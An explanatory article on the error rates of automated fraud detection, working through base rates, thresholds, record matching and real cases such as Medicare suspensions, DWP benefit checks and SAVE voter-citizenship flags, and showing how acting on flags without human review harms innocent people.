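# Error rates of automated fraud detection and the risks of acting on its results without human review

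## What does an automated fraud-detection system decide, and where can a person check it?

Automated fraud detection uses software to search claims, payments or accounts for signs that someone is obtaining money dishonestly. Welfare agencies, tax offices, health insurers and banks use it. The software applies rules, compares records or calculates a score, and flags a person, claim or transaction as suspect. Some organisations pass every flag to an investigator, while others let the software stop a payment or issue a debt before anyone has looked at the case, so a mistake first harms the person whose case was flagged.

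Volume is the main reason for automating fraud detection. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. Its anti-fraud centre has roughly 500 staff and is responsible for 4 to 5 million claims a day, according to FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has 'longer leash' to fight fraud now*, which reports a talk by the centre's acting director, Jeneen Iwugo. That is about 8,000 to 10,000 claims per employee per day. CMS also has little time, with a 14-day window for paying an electronic claim, according to the consultancy Guidehouse. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, reports in *Medicare* (2026) that clinicians and coders read the medical records behind fewer than 1% of claims.

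Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits to around 24.3 million people, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026). To estimate how many payments are wrong, trained staff check a random sample of claims, usually with a telephone interview for each. The latest round covered 13,043 claims, about 0.05% of those in payment, according to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026).

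Agencies also expect software to find bad claims more often than random checks do. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* repeats a claim that one DWP model is three times more effective than manual sampling at finding high-risk claims. This figure is relative, so if random checks find one bad claim in a hundred, a method three times as good finds three in a hundred, and the other 97 people still have to answer questions.

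### From record to penalty

A hypothetical claimant works part-time and applies for a benefit that depends on her income. She states her earnings, her rent and who lives with her. The agency stores her answers and collects other records, such as the wages her employer reports to the tax office. Software compares her answers with these records and flags a month in which her employer reported higher earnings than she did.

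At this point the agency knows that two figures differ. She may have hidden a second job, but a bonus may also have arrived early, the employer may have typed a wrong number, or the wage record may belong to another woman with the same name.

The next step is to decide whether the difference means she received too much, and whether she intended to deceive. The adverse action follows, which is a step that harms her, such as a suspended payment, a debt or a fine. Finally, she may appeal, and will probably need payslips and bank statements. The flag and the decision are separate steps even when one program carries out both within a second.

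In Medicare, several people can check a fraud risk score before it leads to action against a provider. CMS's Fraud Prevention System gives each provider (a doctor, clinic or equipment supplier) a risk score based on its billing. Contractors sort the resulting leads, and where they suspect fraud they interview patients, visit premises and read records. They may then recommend that CMS suspend payments or expel the provider, and they refer evidence of potential fraud to law enforcement. CMS officials have said that the agency has no authority to deny an individual claim based solely on data analytics. GAO notes that only a court or another adjudicating body can determine whether an act is fraud.

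### Rules, matches and scores

Detectors come in three main kinds. The first is the fixed rule, a condition that somebody writes in advance. One Medicare rule flags providers whose claims for a single day add up to more than 24 hours of care. The provider can see exactly what triggered the flag and can respond, for example by showing that a clerk entered a week's visits under one date.

Record matching links two files, looks for conflicts or overlaps, and flags records that appear to concern the same person. CMS has compared states' membership lists for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and for the related children's programme. CMS's chief operating officer, Kim Brandt, testified that in 2024 an average of 1.2 million people each month were on the lists of two or more states (US Department of Health and Human Services [HHS], 2026). Some may have enrolled twice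 on purpose, but a family that moved produces the same match if the first state never removed it from its list. From January 2027, states must also compare their Medicaid lists with the federal file of deaths at least once a quarter.

Developers produce a machine-learned score by training software on old claims, each with a label such as "fraudulent" or "legitimate". The software works out which combinations of features went with which label. If officials wrongly labelled some of the old claims as fraud, the model will reproduce part of that mistake in its scores. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses such a model for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on a low income. New claimants can ask for an advance on their first payment, and DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a classifier that assesses the risk of each request before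 DWP pays it. DWP made 1.4 million of these advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. According to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, the model gives each claimant a risk score and flags those above a threshold for staff to review.

Some statistical detectors need no labels. CMS and its contractors compare a provider with others in the same specialty or area and look for sudden jumps in billing. A jump can have an innocent cause, such as a seasonal illness, so the contractors consult medical coders and health professionals when they build the models.

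Older methods of fraud detection are still more common than machine learning. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners and the software company SAS surveyed anti-fraud specialists for the *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026). About half of the respondents' organisations used business rules, and about half used anomaly detection. A quarter used artificial intelligence or machine learning, up from 18% in 2024, and 29% had automated routine investigation tasks. These shares are a rough indication at best, because only 713 of the 77,392 members contacted, less than 1%, sent usable replies.

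### Where the human review sits

Human review means that a person assesses the flagged case and has the authority to reject the flag. An employee who only forwards the computer's letter is not reviewing the case. Agencies arrange this review in four ways, which differ mostly in who bears the cost while the facts are still unclear.

A decision is solely automated when it takes effect without any person having assessed the case. Medicare's payment software refuses a claim when a required field is empty, or when the claim combines services that a provider should not bill together. These refusals enforce payment rules and are not findings of fraud. CMS also uses automatic denials in fraud cases, against providers whom contractors have already singled out and those who fail to send medical records on time. For fiscal years 2022 to 2024, GAO lists 26,819 providers with these denials and 1,163 whose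 records were reviewed manually before payment. Both counts include some providers more than once.

A person can review a flagged claim before any adverse action is taken, so the claimant keeps her money, or waits a little for it, during the review. DWP says its advances model works this way. Its own *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) reports that a person always intervenes, and that this employee sees no risk rating and does not learn that a model produced the referral. It also reports that DWP mixes in control cases that the model did not rate as high-risk. The design is meant to guard against bias in the reviewer, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence.

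The full inquiry can come after the adverse action, once payment has already stopped. Medicare's payment suspensions come close to this arrangement, although people take part from the start. Bethany Messick of CMS said in a webinar, reported by MeriTalk, that subject experts remain responsible for decisions before the agency acts. CMS may suspend payments during an investigation if it has a credible allegation of fraud. A recent campaign suspended 808 hospice and home-care providers. When providers challenged the suspensions, investigations upheld 80% of the decisions, according to *Medicare's new approach to halting fraud is paying off* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an opinion piece that presents the agency's own case. The other 20% did not stand, and those providers had gone without Medicare payments in the meantime.

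An agency saves the most staff time if a person reviews a case only when the penalised claimant appeals. To appeal, the claimant has to notice the letter, understand it, meet the deadline and find the documents. If they don't appeal, a wrong decision stays in force.

### Counting the errors

The software can flag a fraudulent claim or miss it, and it can flag a legitimate claim or leave it unflagged. The table shows a hypothetical system that checks 1,000 claims, 10 of them fraudulent.

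| | Fraudulent | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 972 | 974 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The 18 innocent people with a flag are the false positives. Several measures follow from the same table, each with its own denominator:

- The base rate is the share of all checked claims that are in fact fraudulent: 10 of 1,000, or 1%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of all innocent people whom the system flags: 18 of 990, or 1.8%.
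- The wrong share of flags is the share of flagged people who are innocent: 18 of 26, or 69%. Statisticians call this the false discovery rate.
- Recall is the share of real fraud that the system flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- Accuracy is the share of all claims that the system sorts correctly: 8 plus 972, or 980 of 1,000, which is 98%.

A seller could truthfully advertise this system as 98% accurate, and a lawyer for the flagged claimants could truthfully tell a court that most of its flags are wrong. The seller's figure includes the 972 innocent people whom the system left alone, while the lawyer counts only the people it flagged. The two figures differ so much mainly because fraud is rare among the 1,000 claims. Software that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate here and catch no fraud. "Error rate" is even less clear than "accuracy", because it could mean the 2% of all claims that the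 system sorts wrongly, the 1.8% of innocent claimants it flags, the 69% of flagged claimants who are innocent, or the 20% of frauds it misses.

When a system produces a score, the agency can adjust the threshold for flagging someone. Lowering it catches more fraud but usually flags more innocent people. According to MeriTalk, the US student-aid office uses reports from colleges to judge whether its settings are blocking eligible applicants, and flagged applicants can present further proof of identity.

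Agencies often publish only a reversal rate, the share of re-examined decisions that are overturned. Suppose the agency penalises all 26 flagged people, five of the innocent ones appeal and win, and one of the guilty appeals and loses. The reversal rate is five of six, or 83%, but only 19% of all 26 penalties are reversed. The true share of wrong penalties is 69%, which neither figure shows. The Medicare figure of 80% upheld has the same limitation, because it covers only the suspensions that providers challenged.

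### Fraud, error and ineligibility

Many claimants are neither cheating nor entitled to all the money they receive, and the table has no category for them. Fraud requires intent, so a claimant who misreads a form and is overpaid has made an honest error, even though they were ineligible for part of the payment. Sometimes the mistake is the agency's own. Suppose that five of the 18 innocent people in the table were overpaid for such reasons. Then 13 of the system's 26 flags are wrong if a flag means an incorrect payment, but 18 are still wrong if it means fraud.

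British statistics partly separate fraud from error. DWP estimates that it overpaid 3.2% of benefit spending, or £9.9 billion, in the financial year ending 2026. Fraud accounts for 2.2 percentage points, claimant error for 0.6 and official error for 0.4. On Universal Credit, the department overpaid 8.5% of spending but 21 in every 100 claims. The headline overpayment rate for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, is 2.3%, which excludes a further 3.6% of spending that went to people who could not reasonably have known they had a change to report.

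These tables also count unproven cases as fraud, because DWP explains that a suspicion of intent is enough for the classification. When a claimant does not send the evidence that reviewers ask for, DWP ends the claim and assumes fraud. It recently began checking the missing evidence when Universal Credit claimants return, and it removes the assumed fraud if the evidence supports the claim. That change alone reduced the previous year's fraud estimate by £130 million.

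American figures combine more categories. Medicare made $63 billion in improper payments in 2026, including 7.3% of all payments in its traditional branch, according to *Medicare Program Integrity* by the health-policy organisation KFF. An improper payment is one that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. The term includes underpayments and payments for treatment that a patient needed and received but for which the paperwork lacks a signature. KFF warns against reading the total as an estimate of fraud. In the talk that FedScoop reported, Iwugo nevertheless spoke of $100 billion in fraud that her office still has to capture, but GAO states that no reliable estimate of Medicare fraud exists. Without one, nobody can fill in the bottom row of the table for Medicare, or tell from a low false-positive rate alone how many of the programme's flags fall on honest providers.

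## Why can an accurate system accuse mostly innocent people?

Three numbers determine what share of a system's flags fall on innocent people: the base rate *p*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*. If an agency checks *N* claims, *pN* of them are fraudulent, and the software flags *rpN* of these. The other (1 − *p*)*N* claims are innocent, and the software flags *f*(1 − *p*)*N* of them. Dividing the wrong flags by all flags cancels *N* and gives:

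wrong share of flags = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*]

A hypothetical agency checks 1,000,000 claims, each from a different person, and 1% of them are fraudulent. Its software has a recall of 90%, so it flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fraudulent claims. Its false-positive rate is 2%, so it also flags 19,800 of the 990,000 innocent people. In total, 69% of its 28,800 flags are wrong. The table repeats the calculation for the same software at two other base rates.

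| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Wrong share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 17% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | 96% |

As fraud becomes rarer, the number of correct flags falls in proportion, but the number of wrong flags hardly changes because most people in every row are innocent. Someone who hears that the software flags only 2% of innocent people may commit the base-rate fallacy of concluding that a flagged person is 98% likely to be guilty.

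In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that detects break-ins on computer networks. The same is true for the hypothetical agency. If its software caught every fraud but its false-positive rate stayed at 2%, 66% of the flags would still be wrong. If recall stayed at 90% and the false-positive rate fell to 0.1%, only 10% would be wrong.

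The probability can also be calculated using odds. The software flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 2% of innocent ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 45, from 1:99 to 45:99, which is a probability of 31%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies this reasoning to weaker evidence, the high-risk label from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. It estimates that the label multiplies the odds of violent reoffending by 4.3. Where 17.3% of defendants reoffend violently, 47% of the labels are correct. If 2% did, the projected figure would be 8%.

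### Base rates in practice

Card fraud is often much rarer than 1%. A public dataset of European card payments contains 492 frauds in 284,807 transactions, or 0.173%, according to *SecureBank* (2025). The hypothetical software would correctly flag about 440 of these payments and wrongly flag about 5,700, so 93% of its flags would be wrong.

Applications for bank accounts are closer to the 1% example. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) describes a million artificial applications modelled on a real bank's records, with fraud between 0.85% and 1.5% depending on the month. It reports that banks typically demand a false-positive rate of 5%, because an honest customer who is turned away may change banks. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, trained a detector on these data and caught 57.9% of the fraud at that rate. If 1% of applications are fraudulent, roughly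 nine in ten flags are wrong, and a flagged application is declined unless someone reviews it.

The base rate also depends on what the agency is looking for. DWP overpays 21 in every 100 Universal Credit claims. If software with the hypothetical error rates looked for any overpayment, about 8% of its flags would be wrong, and more would be wrong if DWP treated them as accusations of fraud. Sometimes an agency has to guess the base rate. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026), DWP assumes a rate for benefits it has never measured, typically that of a similar benefit.

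Developers often test software on data with far more fraud than it will process in use, which inflates the results. *TeleAntiFraud 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for detecting telephone fraud, includes a detector that labels every call as fraud. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of fraud caught with the share of flags that are correct, rises from 0.50 to 0.80 as the test contains more fraud, even though it still flags every honest call.

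### Setting the threshold

Reducing wrong flags can mean missing much more fraud. Bourla (2026), in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*, tested a detector on 118,108 online payments, of which 4,064 were fraudulent. At one threshold, it flagged 1,331 payments, 14% of them wrongly, and caught 28% of the fraud. At a stricter threshold, it flagged 241, 5% of them wrongly, and caught less than 6% of the fraud. Record matching has the same trade-off. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calculates that false positives fall quickly as a system requires more matching details before flagging someone, but the system also misses some of its real targets.

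The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *q* be the probability that a particular claim is fraudulent, C_FP the cost of acting against an innocent person and C_FN the cost of a missed fraud. If the agency acts, its expected cost is (1 − *q*) × C_FP, because the action does damage only if the person is innocent. If it does nothing, its expected cost is *q* × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when the first product is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

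*q* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) is the usual source for this rule. If stopping an innocent person's benefit is four times as bad as missing a fraud, the agency should stop a benefit only when the probability of fraud is above 4/5, or 80%. In the example of one million claims, a flagged claim has a 31% probability of being fraudulent. If the agency stopped payment on all 28,800 flagged claims, it would prevent 9,000 frauds, but the 19,800 wrongful stops would be as bad as missing 79,200. A milder step has a lower threshold. If phoning an innocent claimant is a quarter as bad as missing a fraud, the threshold is 20%, and every flag justifies a call.

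The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the claims the software scores at 80% are fraudulent. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the data must also be representative and large enough. A risk score of 80 out of 100 is no use here unless somebody has checked what share of claims with that score were fraudulent.

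Researchers disagree widely about how the cost of a false positive compares with that of a missed fraud. Bourla counts a wrongly declined payment as 13 times as costly as a missed fraud, because the customer may leave for good. At that ratio, a flag is worth raising only if it is at least 93% likely to be correct. The looser of the two thresholds is then worse than having no detector, and the stricter one saves just 2%. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) instead sets the cost of a false decline at one-tenth of a fraud loss, which lowers the required likelihood to 9%. The 5% false-positive rate that banks demand implies an even lower cost. The threshold that Alves and colleagues needed to reach that rate implies that a wrongly rejected applicant is about one-nineteenth as costly as a missed fraud.

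These cost figures come from businesses that can lose customers. A benefit claimant can't take her claim to another agency, so an agency that counted only its own losses would put the cost of a wrongful stop close to zero. To set a sensible threshold, it has to include the harm to her, such as being unable to pay her rent.

### A second check

A second check can remove most of the wrong flags if its mistakes are independent of the first system's, meaning that whatever misled the software about an innocent person doesn't make the second check more likely to be wrong. Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones. Of the 28,800 flags, 8,100 correct and 1,980 wrong ones remain, so about 20% of the remaining flags are wrong. The agency also misses another 900 frauds.

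When 1% of claims are fraudulent, a claim flagged by both checks is just over 80% likely to be fraudulent. That barely meets the threshold for acting when a wrongful penalty does four times as much harm as a missed fraud. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same two checks produce 810 correct flags and 1,998 wrong ones, an error rate of 71% among flagged claims. Britain dropped a check in its child benefit scheme. In the example with 1% fraud, doing so would increase the number of innocent people facing a penalty tenfold, from 1,980 to 19,800.

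A second check removes far fewer wrong flags if it relies on the same bad data as the first. Suppose that employers' typing errors in the wage file cause half of the 19,800 wrong flags, and that the second check reads wages from the same file. With the same wrong wages, it confirms 90% of these 9,900 flags, the same rate as for real frauds. It confirms 10% of the other 9,900. That leaves 9,900 wrong flags and 8,100 correct ones, so 55% of the remaining flags are wrong. If all the wrong flags came from errors in the shared file, the wrong share would still be 69%, as it was before the second check.

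A human reviewer who relies too heavily on the software's score causes a similar problem. Alves and colleagues simulated fraud analysts who decided borderline applications after the software had declined the top-scoring 5%. The software alone produced losses of 918 on a scale that weighs wrongful rejections against missed frauds. Ordinary simulated analysts reduced this to about 740, but those strongly swayed by the score reduced it only to about 815. Because the analysts were simulated, the experiment illustrates how dependence on a score weakens human review but doesn't measure how strongly real staff depend on one.

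### Targeting high-risk groups

An agency can reduce the share of wrong flags by running the software only on a well-chosen group of claims in which fraud is more common. Suppose it picks 100,000 of the million claims, and this group contains 3,000 of the 10,000 frauds. The base rate is now 3%, and the software raises 2,700 correct flags and 1,940 wrong ones. Even with fraud three times as common, 42% of the flags are wrong, and the agency finds only 27% of all the fraud. For a group of this size to reach a base rate of 10%, it would have to contain every fraud in the scheme.

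If the risk factor is false or out of date, the base rate in the group is still 1% and 69% of the flags are still wrong, but all the wrong flags now fall on members of this group. Selecting people by a risk factor also adds little if the software already uses that factor in its score. Innocent people in the group then score higher than other innocent people, so their false-positive rate is above 2%. In the bank data, for example, fraud is about twice as common in applications from people over 50, but Jesus and colleagues found that the best detectors flagged honest applicants of that age more than three times as often as honest younger applicants.

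Targeted reviews don't always find more errors than random checks would. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that, according to a research group called the Administrative Fairness Lab, only 21% of DWP's Targeted Case Reviews of Universal Credit claims identify a payment error. DWP's random samples find overpayments in the same proportion of claims. The two figures may be based on different definitions of error or cover different periods, but they provide no evidence that the selection works. DWP is now testing a machine-learning model to choose the claims, and says its staff will still make the decisions.

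### When the checked population changes

Error rates measured last year may not hold this year, partly because fraud has become rarer. Universal Credit overpayments fell from 14.7% of spending in the financial year 2022 to 8.5% in 2026, a drop of 42%, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). If the base rate in the example of one million claims fell by the same proportion, from 1% to 0.58%, the share of flags that are wrong would rise from 69% to 79%, even though the software worked just as well.

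Extending a system to new people can do more damage. Suppose an agency tries out its software on claims it already suspects, of which 10% are fraudulent. Only 17% of the flags are wrong, so managers decide to run the software on everyone, and the share of claims that are fraudulent drops to 1%. The new claimants may also have habits that are rare in the trial group, such as irregular hours or long trips abroad. If this doubles the false-positive rate to 4%, the software flags 39,600 innocent people and 81% of its flags are wrong. The trial could not have revealed the higher false-positive rate, because the new claimants were not in it.

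Fraudsters also change their behaviour once they learn what gives them away. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues added two artificial clues to real bank applications and trained 50 models on the resulting data. They then made the clues worthless, as if the fraudsters had adapted. The models that had looked best now caught less fraud, because they had relied on the two clues and neglected other useful patterns.

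How fast a detector gets worse depends partly on its design. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tracked a detector that looks for unusual payments without using fraud labels. Its F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four consecutive periods, and retraining helped only a little. Part of the fall may reflect the lower fraud rate at the end, since F1 depends on that rate. A classifier trained on labelled fraud showed no significant decline over the same periods. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) used the same payment dataset and also found that one model barely changed over time while another became clearly worse at ranking frauds above honest payments.

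An agency that watches only the totals can miss such changes. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* gives an example in which wrongful declines shifted from some groups of customers to others while the overall decline rate stayed between 12.4% and 13.0%.

Retraining can make the problem worse if the new training data contain the previous model's mistakes. A bank never finds out whether a blocked applicant was honest, but banks commonly label blocked applications as fraud when they train the next model. Pombal and colleagues repeated this cycle on the real bank data, each time setting the threshold to give an apparent false-positive rate of 5%. By the last round, the actual rate among older applicants had risen from 8% to 30%, while the bank's own figures would still have shown 5%.

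## Why do identity checks point to the wrong person?

In the hypothetical case where an employer seemed to report higher earnings than the claimant did, she may have hidden nothing, because the wage record may belong to another woman with the same name. Before software can find a conflict between two files, it has to work out which records concern the same person. This is easy if both files contain the same unique number, entered correctly. Often they don't, so the software has to compare names, birth dates and addresses, which people share, change and misspell.

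### Matching records

Exact matching links two records only when the chosen fields are identical. The software misses the link if a clerk types Catherine as Katherine or a woman takes a new surname when she marries, yet it will link two strangers who have the same name and birth date. An agency can loosen the rule, for instance by accepting similar spellings, but then more strangers will match.

Probabilistic record linkage weighs the evidence from each field instead. Most versions go back to Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). For each field, the method needs to know how often two records agree if they belong to the same person, and how often they agree by chance if they belong to different people:

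weight of an agreement = log₂(probability if same person / probability if different people)

Suppose two records of the same person show the same surname 95% of the time. If one person in 100 has that surname, agreement is 95 times as likely for the same person as for two strangers, which gives a weight of 6.6. If only one person in 100,000 has it, the ratio is 95,000 and the weight is 16.5. A disagreement counts against a link by only 4.3 points for the common surname, because typing mistakes and marriage can cause one person's records to show different surnames.

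The software adds up the weights for all fields. It links pairs of records whose total is above an upper threshold and rejects those below a lower one. Fellegi and Sunter left the pairs in between to a clerk, so an agency that removes the clerk leaves these doubtful cases to the software. Adding the weights also assumes that the fields agree independently of one another. This assumption fails for twins, who usually share a surname, a birth date and, for years, an address.

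### Same name, same birth date

A matching name and birth date are strong proof of identity when checking one person, but a program that looks for duplicates compares every pair of people, so it can match different people by chance. Suppose 1,000 people have the same name and their births are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,915 days. Each person has less than a 5% chance of sharing a birth date with any of the others. But the group contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, so about 499,500 / 21,915, or 23, of them will have the same birth date.

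Doubling the number of people with the same name from 1,000 to 2,000 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so the expected number of pairs who share a birth date rises from 23 to 91. Fashions in names make such matches more likely, because people with the same name are often close in age. If the 1,000 people were all born within 20 years, about 68 pairs would share a birth date. Comparing the last four digits of their US Social Security numbers as well would remove nearly all of these coincidences. Those digits have 10,000 possible values, so the expected number of matching pairs among 1,000 people would fall from 23 to about 0.002.

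The credit bureau TransUnion used software that checked people against a US Treasury list by comparing only first and last names, not birth dates, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). The list names terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. In 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer in California, and TransUnion's credit report on him carried an alert that his name matched one on the list. The dealer refused to sell him the car, and his wife bought it instead.

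If 1,000 people shared a name and one of them were on the sanctions list, a check by name alone would flag all 1,000, 999 of them wrongly. Comparing birth dates as well would leave an average of 0.05 wrong flags. Ramirez sued TransUnion on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained an alert from such a name-only check. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during a seven-month period, and the Supreme Court allowed only this group to claim damages for the false alerts.

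Kansas ran a much larger matching programme, the Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck. Participating states sent in their voter lists, and Crosscheck flagged registrations in different states with the same first name, last name and birth date. In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) counted the pairs of votes in the 2012 presidential election that matched on these three details, then subtracted the pairs they would expect by coincidence, allowing for the popularity of names in different years. From the remainder, they estimated that about one voter in 4,000 had voted twice. Even that estimate may be too high, because officials sometimes mark the wrong person as having voted.

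For some states, the researchers also had the last four digits of voters' Social Security numbers, which helped them tell whether two matching registrations belonged to the same person. One suggested use of Crosscheck was to cancel the older registration in each matching pair. Goel and colleagues estimated that this could impede about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. The ratio is high mainly because hardly anyone votes twice, while lists of millions of voters contain many matching pairs in which nobody voted twice. A state that investigated each pair before cancelling a registration would block fewer legitimate votes.

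### The right person with an outdated record

An identity check can also match the right person to outdated information. In 2019, Texas officials announced that they had identified 95,000 registered voters as potential noncitizens, who may not vote in federal elections. According to The Texas Tribune (2025), the state had relied on outdated data, and many of these voters were naturalised citizens.

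Texas tried again in 2025 with SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a federal system that agencies had mostly used to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. That year, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) linked SAVE to Social Security records and let states upload their entire voter lists. SAVE has since checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,300, according to the government's figures in Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). The groups challenging SAVE in court pointed out that the government had not released the system's error rate.

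SAVE first looks up citizenship in Social Security records. Immigrants often receive a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the Social Security Administration has historically relied on them to come in and report the change (Putterman, 2026, *Is the federal SAVE tool booting naturalized citizens from voter rolls?*). If the Social Security records don't show that the voter is a citizen, DHS searches other databases, but an investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that it can't always find the right entry. DHS's own records are better, but searching them requires an immigration number that election offices don't collect.

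Errors can also arise because a child born abroad can become a citizen automatically when the parents do, without ever receiving a certificate. DHS has acknowledged that misspelt names and transposed digits can produce wrong results too, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters*. SAVE has further review steps for doubtful cases, but DHS's assessment states that they are not available for searches by Social Security number, which states use for voter lists. The immigration agency that runs SAVE told Putterman that it manually checks flags on people who say they are citizens. It is hard to see how both can be true of the bulk searches.

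In October 2025, the Texas Secretary of State announced that a check of more than 18 million voters had identified 2,724 potential noncitizens. Counties had to investigate them, and most relied on letters asking for proof of citizenship. Under Texas law, a county cancels the registration of anyone who doesn't reply within 30 days. Anthony Nel, who came from South Africa as a child and has been a citizen for more than a decade, got a letter that he thought looked like junk mail. He missed the deadline while waiting for a new passport, and Denton County cancelled his registration, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration promotes program to check voter eligibility*.

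SAVE had flagged 84 voters in Denton County. At least 12 proved they were citizens, according to The Texas Tribune, although Michigan Public had earlier put the number at 14. Another 14 were correctly flagged, but they had truthfully stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens, and election staff had registered them anyway. The county cancelled 56 registrations, including Nel's, because the voters had not responded. At least 14% of the flags in Denton were therefore wrong, and the share could be as high as 83% if everyone who failed to respond was a citizen.

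### Checking the flags against other records

Texas already had a way to check many of the flags. Its Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences, asks people who register to vote there for proof of citizenship and keeps copies. The Secretary of State's office did not check these files before sending the list to the counties. It asked for a comparison in May 2026, and in July it told counties to reinstate the citizens they had removed, The Texas Tribune reported.

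By September, Texas had confirmed that 578 of the 2,724 flagged voters were citizens, according to KERA News' *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (2026). SAVE had flagged 506 of the 578 because their passport data was not yet in the system when Texas ran its check. These 578 citizens were only about one in 31,000 of the voters checked, but because noncitizens are so rare on voter lists, they made up 21% of the flags, so at least that share was wrong.

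The true share of errors is probably higher than the known 21%, because the remaining flagged voters include people who never answered. In February, a ProPublica and Texas Tribune survey of 97 counties found that just over 5% of flagged voters were citizens. The known share rose to 21% largely because officials looked in another file. Texas has referred 117 of the flagged voters, about 4%, for investigation of possible illegal voting.

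Missouri submitted only voters whom officials already had reason to suspect, about 6,000 in all. The state then told counties to temporarily block the flagged voters from voting while it checked the results. A clerk in Boone County found that her list of 74 included a man whom her own staff had helped to register at his naturalisation ceremony. When Missouri issued corrected lists in January 2026, the county's total fell to 33, so at least 55% of the original flags were wrong. In St. Louis County, the total fell from 691 to 133, so at least 81% were wrong. Checking only suspected noncitizens should have raised the share of noncitizens among the voters checked. It probably also selected many naturalised citizens, whose records are the most likely to be out of date.

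Late updates after naturalisation can't explain every error, because some of the people flagged had US birth records. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the licensing office had mistakenly recorded some voters as having proved their citizenship. The county ran more than 61,000 of them through SAVE, which flagged at least 137. Of those, 60 had voted, according to ABC15's *Maricopa County signed agreement with DHS to check voters' citizenship, documents show*. Investigators found that 52 of the 60 were citizens, and 22 of them had Arizona birth records, according to KJZZ's *Arizona officials sue Maricopa County recorder to restore voting access* (2026).

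Those 22 have been citizens since birth. A possible explanation is that the Social Security Administration only began recording citizenship about 40 years ago, and the licensing mistake affected people who got their licences before 1996. The error rate among the 60 was 87%, but this is weak evidence about the flagged people who had never voted.

The county recorder, Justin Heap, had already marked the flagged voters as ineligible. More than three weeks after prosecutors announced their findings, 25 of the confirmed citizens still could not vote, and state officials sued him. Heap replied that nobody had given him the documents Arizona law requires. Prosecutors decided not to charge the eight noncitizens, because the licensing mistake had put them on the voter list without their knowledge, according to KJZZ's *Maricopa County attorney won't charge 8 noncitizens who voted after MVD glitch*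 (2026).

### Officials' defence and the court rulings

The immigration agency told Congress that SAVE's accuracy was 98% in 2025, down from 99% the year before. According to The Washington Times (2026), this is the share of manual checks that staff got right, so it can't be compared with the share of flags that were wrong in Texas or Missouri. It also can't be the share of all voters that SAVE sorted correctly, because an error rate of 2% among 60 million voters would mean 1.2 million wrong flags, more than 40 times the total number of flags SAVE has raised.

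Officials mostly defend SAVE as a starting point for further investigation. Brian Broderick, who heads the division in charge of it, told ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that when SAVE can't confirm someone's citizenship, the state has to decide what to do. In an April 2026 letter reported by The Texas Tribune, Jane Nelson, then Texas Secretary of State, questioned the accuracy of the data but also called SAVE "a critically important data set". Ohio's Secretary of State, Frank LaRose, argues that voters can restore their registration immediately by showing proof of citizenship.

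Broderick's defence works where officials investigate before they act. Missouri suspended voters before investigating, and a new Ohio law requires election boards to promptly cancel the registration of anyone the Secretary of State identifies as a noncitizen. Even in Texas, where voters had 30 days to respond, many counties treated silence as a reason for removal, although an unanswered letter does not show whether someone is a citizen. LaRose's remedy also depends on the voter finding out in time and having the necessary documents available.

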